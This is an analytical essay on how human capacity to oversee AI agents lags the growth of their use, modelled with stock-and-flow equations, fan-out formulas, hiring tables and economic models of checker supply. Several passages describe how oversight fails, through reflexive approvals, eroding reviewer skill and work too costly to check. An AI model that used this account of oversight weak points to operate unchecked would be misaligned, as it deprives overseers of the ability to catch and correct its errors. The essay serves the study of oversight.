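# Human oversight capacity and the growth of deployed AI agents: stocks, delays and gaps

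## Oversight capacity as a stock that fills slowly

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little step-by-step human direction. People remain responsible for what agents do, so someone has to check the agents' work. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that trained people, evaluation tools and institutions can properly check in a given time. It grows through hiring, training and practice, which take months or years, while the number of agents in use can multiply within a single year. This difference raises the questions of when capacity falls behind the work, why managers and governments may not foresee it, and what they could do about it.

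The oversight load is the amount of AI work that needs checking, measured in the same units as capacity. The oversight gap is the part of the load that exceeds capacity, and coverage is the share of the load that someone actually checks. Suppose a firm's agents write 1,000 code changes a week that need review, and its engineers can properly review 800. The gap is 200 changes a week, and coverage can be at most 80%. It will be lower if the engineers spend their review hours on something else.

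*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses similar terms for AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out, but defines the gap as the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. If the engineers in the example review only 500 changes, the gap by that definition is 500 changes. Lack of capacity explains 200 of them, and the other 300 have some other cause, which hiring might not remove.

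### What the checking consists of

Overseers work at several stages of a system's life. Before release, developers and outside specialists test a model and try to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming). Auditors examine a company's safety and security practices. Once agents are deployed, people approve or refuse their proposed actions and read their output, and after a failure investigators use the logs to reconstruct what happened. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), testing before release cannot replace the later stages because deployed systems usually combine several models with data pipelines and other infrastructure, and a fault may lie in how these fit together.

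*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use agents at work at least weekly. They oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Much of this work happens before there is any output to review, so counting finished reviews understates it. The developers also settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for instance by taking passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of oversight work exist than of how common each kind is.

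Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, want regulators to stop using one word for both approving an action beforehand and auditing it afterwards. They use "control" for preventing failures before or during operation, through hard-coded limits, sandboxes or a person who must give approval. They use "oversight" for detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid them, mostly after the event or at the level of management. Red-teaming counts as oversight because it finds problems that some control must then fix. Control and oversight can achieve different things, but both draw on the same pool of skilled people's hours, so an estimate of capacity has to include both.

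Manheim and Homewood also offer a rough measure of success, coverage × detection × remediation. If reviewers look at 80% of the work, notice half of the errors in it and fix 90% of those, they correct 36% of all errors, assuming errors are spread evenly. Reviewers who read faster cover more work but may well notice a smaller share of the errors in it, which is why the definition of capacity includes the word "properly".

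### The bathtub

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and changes only through its inflows and outflows. Water in a bathtub is the usual example. The tap and the drain are flows, which are rates, so many litres per minute, and the water level is whatever they have left behind so far. Sterman, in *Business Dynamics*, a standard textbook, gives the exact relation, that the net flow is the rate of change of the stock:

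rate of change of the stock = inflow − outflow, or dS/dt = inflow − outflow

A regulator that has 100 trained auditors, qualifies 15 more in a year and loses 10 will have 105 at the end of it. The flow into a stock can change quickly, but the level takes time to follow. Donella Meadows's primer *Thinking in Systems* points out that reducing a stock's outflow raises its level just as increasing its inflow does. A company can enlarge its workforce by hiring or by getting fewer people to quit, possibly at very different cost, but people tend to think of hiring first. Trouble with a stock can also go unnoticed for a while. A town can pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it for years before the aquifer is low enough to suffer damage.

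A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. The important delay for overseers is the training delay, the time it takes a new hire to become a competent overseer. If this delay is two years, an agency that doubles its recruitment today will have no additional qualified staff for two years, whatever its budget.

In a feedback loop, the effects of a change come back to counter or strengthen it. A firm that hires reviewers whenever its backlog grows has a balancing loop, which counters the change, but the loop can fail if news of the backlog arrives late or the response is too weak. A reinforcing loop strengthens the change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review, endless approval requests lead reviewers to approve by reflex, and reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need. Losing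 those skills reduces review capacity, which widens the gap that started the decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the possibility of another loop, in which training reinforces oversight that has already degraded.

System dynamics is the method of simulating how stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops produce behaviour over time. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who joined MIT's new management school in 1956, invented it after talking with people from General Electric. They could not explain why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half the staff. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls finding out how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then working through the consequences week by week in pencil on a notebook page. He found that the company's own decision rules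 could make employment swing even when incoming orders stayed constant.

Forrester later modelled cities and the world economy. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes the purpose of such modelling as finding policies with high leverage and avoiding "policy resistance", where a system's reactions defeat the remedy. *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) gives an example from his city model. When he added a perfect, free job-training programme, unemployment rose because businesses stopped doing their own training, the extra skilled workers displaced others, and the programme attracted unemployed people from elsewhere. This result depends on the model's assumptions about cities, but it shows why a larger inflow of trainees need not increase the stock of skilled people by the same amount.

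### People, tests and know-how

Oversight capacity depends on three stocks, which fill and drain in different ways. The stock of trained people fills as recruits qualify and drains as people leave or change jobs. It can also drain when nobody leaves, if reviewers stop practising and their skill fades.

Evaluation tools and tests form the second stock. Software for logging and monitoring needs upkeep like any other software, but tests have a peculiar drain: they lose value as AI models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat this formally for benchmarks, the standard sets of test items on which developers compare models. The validity of a benchmark, B, is a sum over its items:

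B = Σ w · φ(θ − c) · (1 − z)

Here w is the weight of an item, θ its difficulty, c the capability of the best current models, and z the degree to which the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item best distinguishes between models when its difficulty roughly matches the capability of the best ones. As c rises, the easy items stop contributing, and a model may keep scoring well while its score becomes less informative. The random error in a score is proportional to 1/B, so halving validity quadruples the variance of that error.

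The inflow to this stock is new hard items, which few people have the expertise to write. Esposito and Zhang assume, plausibly, that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. If so, keeping a benchmark valid gets more expensive as models advance. More encouragingly, their formula implies that an item too hard for every present model is of little use now but gains value as models get closer to solving it. Test writers can therefore write such items in advance if they have funding.

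Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this loss of value in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and the differences between their scores are not statistically distinguishable. Nearly half the benchmarks showed saturation, older ones more often, which is consistent with a draining stock. Expert-curated benchmarks lasted longer. Keeping test data private made little difference, which is in tension with Esposito and Zhang's recommendation of protected pools of items, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle whether secrecy helps. Differences in age also confound the comparisons between benchmarks built in different ways.

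The third stock is institutional know-how, such as which logs to trust, whom to call and what went wrong last time. Forrester imagines everyone in an organisation leaving at once and being replaced by people who can read all the written instructions but have no experience of the place. "Chaos would result," he writes, because most of what the organisation runs on is in people's heads, learned through apprenticeship and on the job. This stock shrinks when staff leave, but it can also shrink with no change in headcount if staff lose touch with the work. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who hand their work to AI could lose the ground-level understanding of systems and code that lets them spot errors.

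Managing these stocks requires some idea of their size. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public estimates of total audit capacity and its growth rate. It also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, and that body would need experienced staff too.

### Copying an agent, training an overseer

A firm with one working agent can add another by running a second copy. Chan and colleagues note that automated AI researchers could run in parallel, around the clock, as long as there is computing power for them. The supply of chips and the difficulty of fitting agents into existing work limit this growth, but human overseers, unlike copies of an agent, must each be trained from scratch. Thirteen of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, and even they had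 difficulty reviewing agent-written code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the problem as one of span of control, the amount of activity one person can supervise. A single agent can already strain the span of the person legally responsible for it, and the strain becomes acute when a few people answer for many agents.

*AI and the Accountability Lag*, an essay on a Stanford Law School site, describes a widening gap between how fast AI multiplies consequential actions and how fast institutions can govern them. The argument rests on marginal cost. One more AI output costs very little, but a disputed diagnosis or a denied benefit may need individual attention even if the system produced thousands in a batch. The essay uses the economic term "elasticity" for how much an institution's ability to explain, intervene and correct grows with the system's output. Its proposed test is to ask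 which checking mechanisms would also grow if use of the system rose a hundredfold.

If use rose a hundredfold, automatic logs would more or less keep up, since they run on the same kind of machinery as the agents, but a clinician who has to look at each scan would not. Suppose a hospital checks everything today and could check ten times as much with better tools and more hiring. After a hundredfold rise in use, it would check at most 10%. The essay offers examples but no measurements, so it cannot show how large the lag is anywhere. Still, a particular institution would find it hard to evade the question of whether its oversight would keep up, because it would have to name people and tools in its answer.

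A serious objection is that the checkers could also be AI systems. Agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored continuously in a way that employees would not accept, and Chan and colleagues expect that automated research could speed up the development of automated oversight tools. If such tools did most of the checking reliably, oversight capacity could be copied almost as easily as agents, and the slow filling of the human stocks would matter much less. *Law at the Speed of AI* cautions that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that finding a problem does not prevent it. It also cites Zhu and colleagues, who find that human oversight scales worst for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. Automated checking will presumably go furthest where verification is easy, leaving people to handle the hard cases and check the automated systems.

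### Shortages that hiring does not cure

*AI and the Accountability Lag* mentions a claim-review system at the US health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that rate, a physician would get through 3,000 claims an hour, compared with 12 at five minutes each. It is unclear from this figure alone whether Cigna had too few physicians or had designed a process that did not require them to read each claim. In the second case, adding physicians would have produced more denials at the same speed.

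Coverage can therefore be low by choice, and Chan and colleagues stress that a firm with the capacity for oversight may still forgo it because of cost or negligence. The temptation is unusually strong with agents because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, oversight costs money and also undercuts the autonomy that makes agents worth deploying.

Overseers also need authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing oversight arrangements, lists authority separately from competencies. For a health regulator, it might include the power to restrict a system's use or withdraw its certification. A skilled reviewer without such power can write an excellent report that changes nothing. Other bodies have authority but lack technical capacity. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers who might audit the AI systems of US agencies and names bodies that already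 have an official role, including the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It argues that "deference to audit requires auditors" and so concludes that these bodies would need investment in technical capacity.

Institutions often lack both the mandate and the staff to respond to an AI system's output. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports such cases, drawing on assessments of AI systems in the Global South. It is hard to tell from outside whether an institution lacks the mandate, the staff or both, because a document that promises human review reads the same in each case. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) finds that existing guidance calls for review but gives no way to confirm that qualified reviewers exist, that they can override the system, or that they have somewhere to refer difficult cases. Hiring more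 reviewers makes sense once someone has checked that reviewers have the power to override and a place to refer cases.

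## When the gap opens: a small model worked in numbers

This section uses a small model with invented numbers to illustrate how quickly an oversight gap can open and how much hiring it would take to close it. The model first calculates how many overseers a given number of AI agents requires, then tracks the stock of trained overseers year by year as that requirement grows.

### How many agents one person can oversee

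Roboticists worked out a similar conversion in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several robots at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define "fan-out" as the number of robots one person can operate effectively. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again.

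fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an AI agent runs unattended for 27 minutes and each intervention takes 3 minutes. In that time an overseer can attend to nine other agents before returning to the first, so one person can oversee 27/3 + 1 = 10 agents, a number called the fan-out. A firm with 10,000 such agents needs 1,000 overseers, and if it doubles the number of agents while both times stay the same, it needs 2,000.

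Ten agents is a ceiling because overseeing them takes all of the overseer's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the overseer in the example could handle seven agents.

Cummings and Mitchell, who study drones, also point out that a drone in trouble often has to wait, either because another drone needs help at the same time or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They therefore add wait time to interaction time in the formula. If the wait averaged 3 minutes in the example above, fan-out would drop from 10 to 27/6 + 1 = 5.5. In their simulation, with four drones per operator, including wait times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing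 track of the situation rather than from queues. The reduction was 36% even in a highly automated version where operators stepped in only for exceptions.

The formula has a mixed record as a predictor. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people direct teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which fetched objects from a maze and had to get out within eight minutes. Teams of four to six did best. Teams of eight collected no more objects than teams of six, and both left more robots behind than smaller teams did. None of the four prediction methods tested, including the formula with and without wait times, consistently gave the right answer. The basic formula gave higher estimates when the two times were measured on larger teams, because people with only a few robots tended to micromanage them, which shortened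 the neglect time. Adding wait times made the estimates steadier but too low.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, find that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. They attribute this to neglect time, which conflates how long a robot can manage by itself with how long the person believes it can. The greater the difference between the two, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robot would allow. A fan-out of 10 is therefore a rough conversion rate that depends on the overseer as well as the agent. A maze experiment with 12 people cannot settle its value for software.

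Waiting probably does less harm with software than with aircraft. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents that share one intermittently available person. In its model, an agent waiting for an answer can continue with the parts of its task that do not depend on it, or keep looking for the answer itself. A drone with a failed engine has no such option. But software compares less well when an agent has made a mistake that nobody has noticed, because the agent may build on the mistake for as long as it runs.

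OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This is an average over people who had other things to do besides overseeing agents, so it does not show how many agents one person could have overseen.

### Why longer tasks can need longer checks

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of unattended time to interaction time, so it rises if agents run longer between interventions and interaction time stays the same. Raising the unattended time from 27 to 57 minutes would double the fan-out from 10 to 20. But if each intervention then took 6 minutes instead of 3, the fan-out would be only 10.5.

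Olsen and Goodrich already saw that the two times are not independent. In their example, a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator ends up worse off. They divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that plan. They think understanding the situation is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. This part would grow with AI agents, because after an agent has worked for three hours, its overseer has three hours of decisions to catch up on.

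Some evidence from software development supports this. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that when agents submit code changes for approval, larger changes tend to attract more comments and reviews. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and divided the supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing things by hand and updating reusable instructions. Timing only the interruptions would miss most of this work and overestimate the fan-out.

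People also still step in during long tasks. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

However, better agents may need less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't include how long each intervention took, so we can't tell from them whether the overseers' total effort fell.

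Accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much checking an agent needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. If every review took equally long, the first would need about a third more overseers. A firm therefore has to measure the checking directly to know its oversight load. The model avoids this difficulty by holding fan-out at 10, so the number of overseers needed grows exactly as fast as the number of agents.

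### A hiring surge against yearly doubling

A firm has 1,000 trained overseers and needs 1,000. Each year 10% of them leave, and until now the firm has replaced them by hiring 100 people a year, who take two years to train. In year 0 the firm sees that its use of agents will soon start doubling every year, and it raises hiring to 400 a year. All recruits start on the same day each year, and the firm counts its trained overseers on that day, including those who have just qualified.

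| Year | Overseers needed | Trained overseers | Coverage | Gap, in overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 33% | 2,700 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,570 | 20% | 6,430 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1,813 | 11% | 14,187 |

In year 1 the number of overseers stays the same, because 100 people leave and the 100 who qualify started training before the surge. The first 400 arrive in year 2. In year 3 another 400 qualify, but 130 leave because the 10% departure rate now applies to a larger staff. By year 4 the firm has 81% more overseers than at the start, but it needs 16 times the starting number. Coverage is therefore 11%, compared with 6% if the firm had kept hiring 100 a year.

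Coverage falls by half in the first year, before the surge can have any effect. Slower growth would reduce the problem but not remove it. If load grew by 20% a year, coverage would drop to 83% in year 1, recover to about 90% in years 2 and 3 as the new overseers arrived, and then start falling again. The later fall happens because a constant intake of 400 a year can never support more than 4,000 overseers, since at that size 400 leave each year. The firm would need more than 4,000 within eight years at 20% growth, whereas with yearly doubling it needs 4,000 in year 2, long before its staff approaches that number.

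Yearly doubling keeps the arithmetic simple and is a plausible assumption for some kinds of agents. A later analysis by Anthropic, with usage data up to April 2026, looked at projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Coding agents were active in more than twice as large a share of them as in late 2025. However, this share does not measure how much work needs checking, and one period of fast growth does not establish a yearly rate.

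### How much hiring would keep up

Since a fixed intake eventually falls behind any steady growth, suppose that the firm lets its hiring grow with the load. Let L be the number of overseers needed, growing at a continuous rate g, which is about 0.69 for yearly doubling. At every moment the firm hires at a yearly rate of a times L. Recruits qualify after T years, and trained overseers leave at a yearly rate d. The stock S of trained overseers then follows the bathtub equation, with a delayed inflow:

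dS/dt = a · L(t − T) − d · S

The people who qualify today started T years ago, when the load was smaller by a factor of exp(−gT). So the inflow is a · exp(−gT) · L, where L is today's load. In the long run the stock settles at a constant ratio c to the load. It then grows at the same rate as the load, which makes dS/dt equal to g · c · L. Putting this into the equation and dividing by L gives

g · c = a · exp(−gT) − d · c

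and therefore

c = a · exp(−gT) / (g + d)

Coverage tends to c, or to 100% if c is larger than 1, in which case the firm has more overseers than it needs. The influence of the starting position fades at the rate g + d.

Growth appears twice in the formula. It is in the denominator because the firm has to enlarge its staff at rate g as well as replace those who leave, and in the exponential because the firm has to hire for the larger load it will have when the recruits are ready. With yearly doubling and a two-year delay, the load quadruples during training, so exp(−gT) is a quarter. Full coverage (c = 1) then requires a = (0.69 + 0.1) × 4, or about 3.2 hires a year for each overseer needed now. Without growth, it requires only 0.1, to replace those who leave. A firm that needs 1,000 overseers now would have to hire at a rate of about 3,200 a year, compared with 100 without growth, and a year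 later the rate would have to be about 6,400.

The formula spreads hiring over the whole year. If all recruits start on one day, as in the table, the same reasoning gives an intake of 2.2 times the overseers needed on that day. Even if the firm hired at this rate, starting with 2,200 people in year 0 and doubling the intake every year after that, coverage would fall to 50% in year 1, then rise to 78% in year 2 and 90% in year 3.

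Better tools can considerably reduce the hiring required, provided the checks stay as good. If the work each overseer can properly check grows at rate p, the number of overseers needed grows at g − p, which replaces g in both places in the formula. Suppose the load doubles every year but output per overseer rises by 50% a year. The number of overseers needed then grows by a third each year, and the required hiring drops from 3.2 to about 0.7 per overseer now needed. If output per overseer also doubled every year, the firm could go back to hiring 100 people.

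### Recruits take up their teachers' time

So far the recruits have cost nothing until they qualify. In practice, experienced overseers have to train them, and while they are teaching they are not checking. Sterman's *Business Dynamics* represents this as a chain of two stocks, "rookies" and experienced employees. Hiring fills the first stock, and people move into the second as they learn. In the meantime rookies produce less than a full share of work and use some of the experienced employees' time. If trainees do no useful checking at all, the firm's capacity is

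capacity = trained overseers − m × trainees

where m is the share of an overseer's time that each trainee takes up.

Assume that m is a quarter and that the original capacity of 1,000 already allows for training the usual 100 recruits a year. The surge adds 300 extra trainees in year 0 and another 300 in year 1. After that the extra number stays at 600, because a new intake replaces each one that qualifies. Training them takes the time of 75 overseers at first and 150 from year 1 onwards. Capacity over the five counts is now 925, 850, 1,150, 1,420 and 1,663. In year 1, when the load has already doubled, the surge lowers capacity by 15%, and coverage is 42.5% instead of 50%. A manager who judged the surge by its first year might well cancel it just before it would have started to raise capacity.

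Software engineers know a similar effect as Brooks's law. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Those who know the project have to teach the newcomers, someone has to divide up the work again, and more people have to coordinate with each other. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies only partly to oversight. New overseers also need teaching from experienced ones, but oversight continues and can make up the time spent on training, whereas a late project may end before its recruits become useful. Overseers who check separate cases also have less need to coordinate than programmers who build a single system.

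*Problems Caused by Soft Factors*, from a management textbook, describes a firm in which overwork was driving away both staff and clients. Hiring turned out to be the worst possible response, because the new people did not know the clients or the firm's procedures and the overworked staff had to coach them. The firm eventually reduced its workload by dropping some clients. This is one case, told to illustrate a lesson, but the mechanism is the same as in the formula.

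Teaching also limits how fast a stock of overseers can grow. If hiring doubles every year and training takes two years, the firm ends up with about 3.4 trainees for every trained overseer. This ratio does not depend on how many people the firm hires at first, because a larger intake produces more trainees now and proportionally more overseers later. If each trainee takes a quarter of an overseer's time, teaching takes 86% of the overseers' hours. To provide full coverage with the remaining 14%, the firm would have to hire about 22 people a year per overseer now needed, instead of 3.2. If each trainee took 30% of an overseer's time, no amount of hiring would be enough, because the trainees would need more hours of teaching than the overseers have. If hiring grew by 20% a year instead of doubling, teaching at a quarter of an overseer's time per trainee would take about 17% of the overseers'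 hours, which a firm could plausibly spare.

These results are sensitive to m, which is hard to know for overseers of AI agents. Classroom teaching, with one overseer for thirty trainees, would lower m a lot, and letting trainees do the simpler checks would too. But m could be high where overseers learn mainly by apprenticeship.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, overseers leave at the same rate and check equally well whether coverage is 100% or 11%. Real employees react to pressure. *Cutting corners and working overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) proposes that service businesses are prone to a gradual loss of quality because their product is intangible and depends on labour. *Death Spirals and Virtuous Cycles* (Oliva and Sterman, 2010) simulates a spiral in which pressure to increase output leads to burnout and corner-cutting, quality and revenue fall, and the business cuts its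 capacity further. The same feedback loops can work in a firm's favour if it gets enough staff and time to improve its service and then invests the gains. The analogy is imperfect because a regulator does not lose customers in this way, but its staff can certainly burn out. Adding this feedback to the model would make the results in the later rows of the table worse.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It counts all work as equally important, although a firm that can check only 11% of the work would presumably start with the most dangerous part. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If overseers could identify such actions in advance, checking a small share of the work might prevent much of the serious harm. They could not do this reliably when the danger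 comes from a combination of many steps that each look harmless.

The load in the model also grows regardless of the gap. A firm that cannot check its agents could stop adding more, which would be a balancing loop, and the load cannot double every year forever. How long the doubling lasts matters because each further year halves the coverage that a fixed staff can provide.

Finally, the model assumes that a firm can hire as many suitable people as it likes at any time, and it doesn't specify a wage. With yearly doubling, the firm would soon need more recruits than most professions have members. In published economic models of checkers, the number of people who train for the work depends on its pay and on their other options.

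## Economic models of the supply of human checkers

People usually learn to judge a kind of work by first doing it themselves, often as juniors on its simpler tasks. If AI agents take over those tasks, they add to the oversight load and may also cut off the supply of future overseers. Three economics papers from 2026 model this risk. In all three, a firm can't simply buy as much checking skill as it needs when it needs it, because the skill available now depends on the practice people got earlier.

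### More output for the same checkers

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work into execution, which is producing a first version of something, and evaluation, which is judging whether it is correct and fit for use. When AI makes execution cheap, more output awaits judgement from the same people. The share of it that gets checked is

φ = min{ 1, m + (1 − m) · V / (κG) }

G is the number of outputs, κ is the human effort needed to check each one, and V is the human capacity available. The variable m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. If m is zero, the formula reduces to capacity divided by load.

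In Gan's example, machines check 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. With further doublings, it would approach 0.2, the share that machines check. If machines checked 80% of the output instead, the first doubling would lower the checked share only from 0.9 to 0.85.

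The formula counts a mechanical check as equal to a human one and does not measure how many errors the unchecked output contains. It yields a fall only if cheaper execution increases the volume, which Gan assumes.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so Gan could count both papers and reviews. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of papers under review grew from 1,565 to 19,474, and the number of reviews from 4,764 to 75,859. The number of reviews kept pace with the number of papers, with about four reviews per paper since 2021, up from three in 2019. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it was still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Most of that fall had happened by 2023, too early for AI-written papers to be the main explanation.

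ICLR kept up with submissions partly by requiring, since 2025, that each one have an author who is registered to review, so new papers bring new reviewers. A company cannot recruit overseers from among its agents in this way unless it lets AI check AI. ICLR had less success adding area chairs, the more senior checkers who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that between 2024 and 2025 submissions rose by 60% and the list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs rose by only 32%, so submissions per area chair increased from 11.6 to 14.1.

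The conference records also show that m depends on what an organisation does as well as on what is technically possible. About half of ICLR's submissions contain claims that someone could in principle check by re-running code, but the conference doesn't re-run it. Reviewers read these papers just as they read papers built on mathematical proofs, and Gan finds that reviewing changed in much the same way for both kinds.

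### Work that nobody can afford to check

Some work goes unchecked because checking it costs too much, even if qualified people have the time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in the economy:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w · t / S

Here i is the difficulty of the task for a machine, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse. In the cost to verify, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. That time can range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. The cost is divided by S because an experienced person can often anticipate the outcome.

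Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole waiting time, even though an expert can do other things while waiting, on the grounds that whoever approves the work remains liable for it until the outcome is known. Where nobody holds checkers responsible, the formula overstates the cost of a check.

Firms give a task to an agent if the cost to automate it is below the wage. They can afford to check the agent's work if the cost to verify it is below B, the most they are willing to spend on verification. Work falls into four zones, depending on which of these two conditions it meets.

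| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for an agent to do | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Cheaper for a person to do | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone, where agents are cheaper than people and firms can afford to check their work. If agents are cheaper for 60% of tasks, and firms can afford to check three quarters of those, the verifiable share is 45%. Another 15% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms have a reason to use agents without checking them. As computing power grows, the cost to automate falls for every task, while the cost to verify does not change. Agents eventually become cheaper than people for every task, and all the tasks that firms cannot afford to check end up in the Runaway Risk Zone.

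Rearranging the formula for the cost to verify shows that a firm can afford a check only if the wait, t, is less than B · S / w, where S is experience. If experience falls by half, so does the longest affordable wait, and long-term work such as corporate strategy is the first to become too expensive to check.

This result holds only if the wage is steady or rises less than proportionally with experience. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let pay rise faster than experience, so the most experienced checkers cost more per check despite being quicker. Under the same formula, losing experience would then make checking cheaper, the opposite of their main result.

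The verifiable share also differs from Gan's checked share in that it doesn't depend on how many tasks agents do. It counts the kinds of task for which a check is worth its price. Catalini and colleagues argue that the growing volume of agent work will eventually force the verifiable share to zero, but this doesn't follow from their definition, which has no term for volume. The conclusion would follow if they added a limit on checkers' hours like the one in Gan's formula.

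### Learning to check by doing the work

In the cost to verify, S is a stock, and Catalini and colleagues give it a version of the bathtub equation:

dS/dt = T(work) + T(practice) − d · S

In the long run, the stock of experience settles at (T(work) + T(practice)) / d. Here T(work) is the share of people's time spent on measurable work, the kind agents can take over, T(practice) is the share spent on simulated practice, and d is the yearly rate at which experience fades.

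Suppose that people spend half their time on measurable work, do no simulated practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. S settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5. If agents then take over four fifths of the measurable work, S moves towards 0.1/0.1 = 1, covering half the distance in about seven years. A check eventually costs five times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. Each firm saves money by automating its entry-level work, but together the firms stop producing the people who could check that work.

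Simulated practice could replace the lost experience, but in this equation an hour of practice teaches exactly as much as an hour of real work, so keeping S at 5 would take every hour that the agents had freed. A more detailed version adds formal education and multiplies practice time by a fidelity factor between 0 and 1, so an hour of practice can never teach more than an hour of real work. Catalini and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic that AI-generated simulations will teach far better than experience on the job. They may be right, but their equation doesn't allow for it. They also see a limit to simulation, because an agent could learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly.

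Experience starts to fall immediately in this model. Gan instead keeps track of cohorts, so that a fall in the number of beginners has no effect on the senior staff for years:

S(next year) = (1 − δ) · S(this year) + μ · N(L years ago)

S is now the number of senior evaluators, δ is their yearly attrition rate, N is the number of novices who entered the profession in a given year, and μ is the fraction of those novices who become senior. At an illustrative attrition rate of 3.3% a year, the gap between the current number of senior evaluators and its new long-run level halves about every 21 years.

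Consider a profession with 1,000 senior evaluators, of whom 33 leave every year and are replaced by 33 newly qualified people. Novices take ten years to become senior. In 2025 the number of novices entering each year halves and stays at that level. There are still 1,000 seniors in 2035. After that the number falls slowly toward 500, reaching about 750 in the mid-2050s. Low turnover protects the profession for a long time, but recovery would also be slow, because a return to normal entry would take another ten years to have any effect.

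Losing half of the senior evaluators takes decades, but a single doubling of the volume to be checked reduces the human part of coverage just as much. If agent use keeps doubling every year, coverage will collapse long before the shortage of juniors matters. The shortage matters most if agent use levels off, because a firm that then expected to catch up by training new evaluators would have too few people to teach them.

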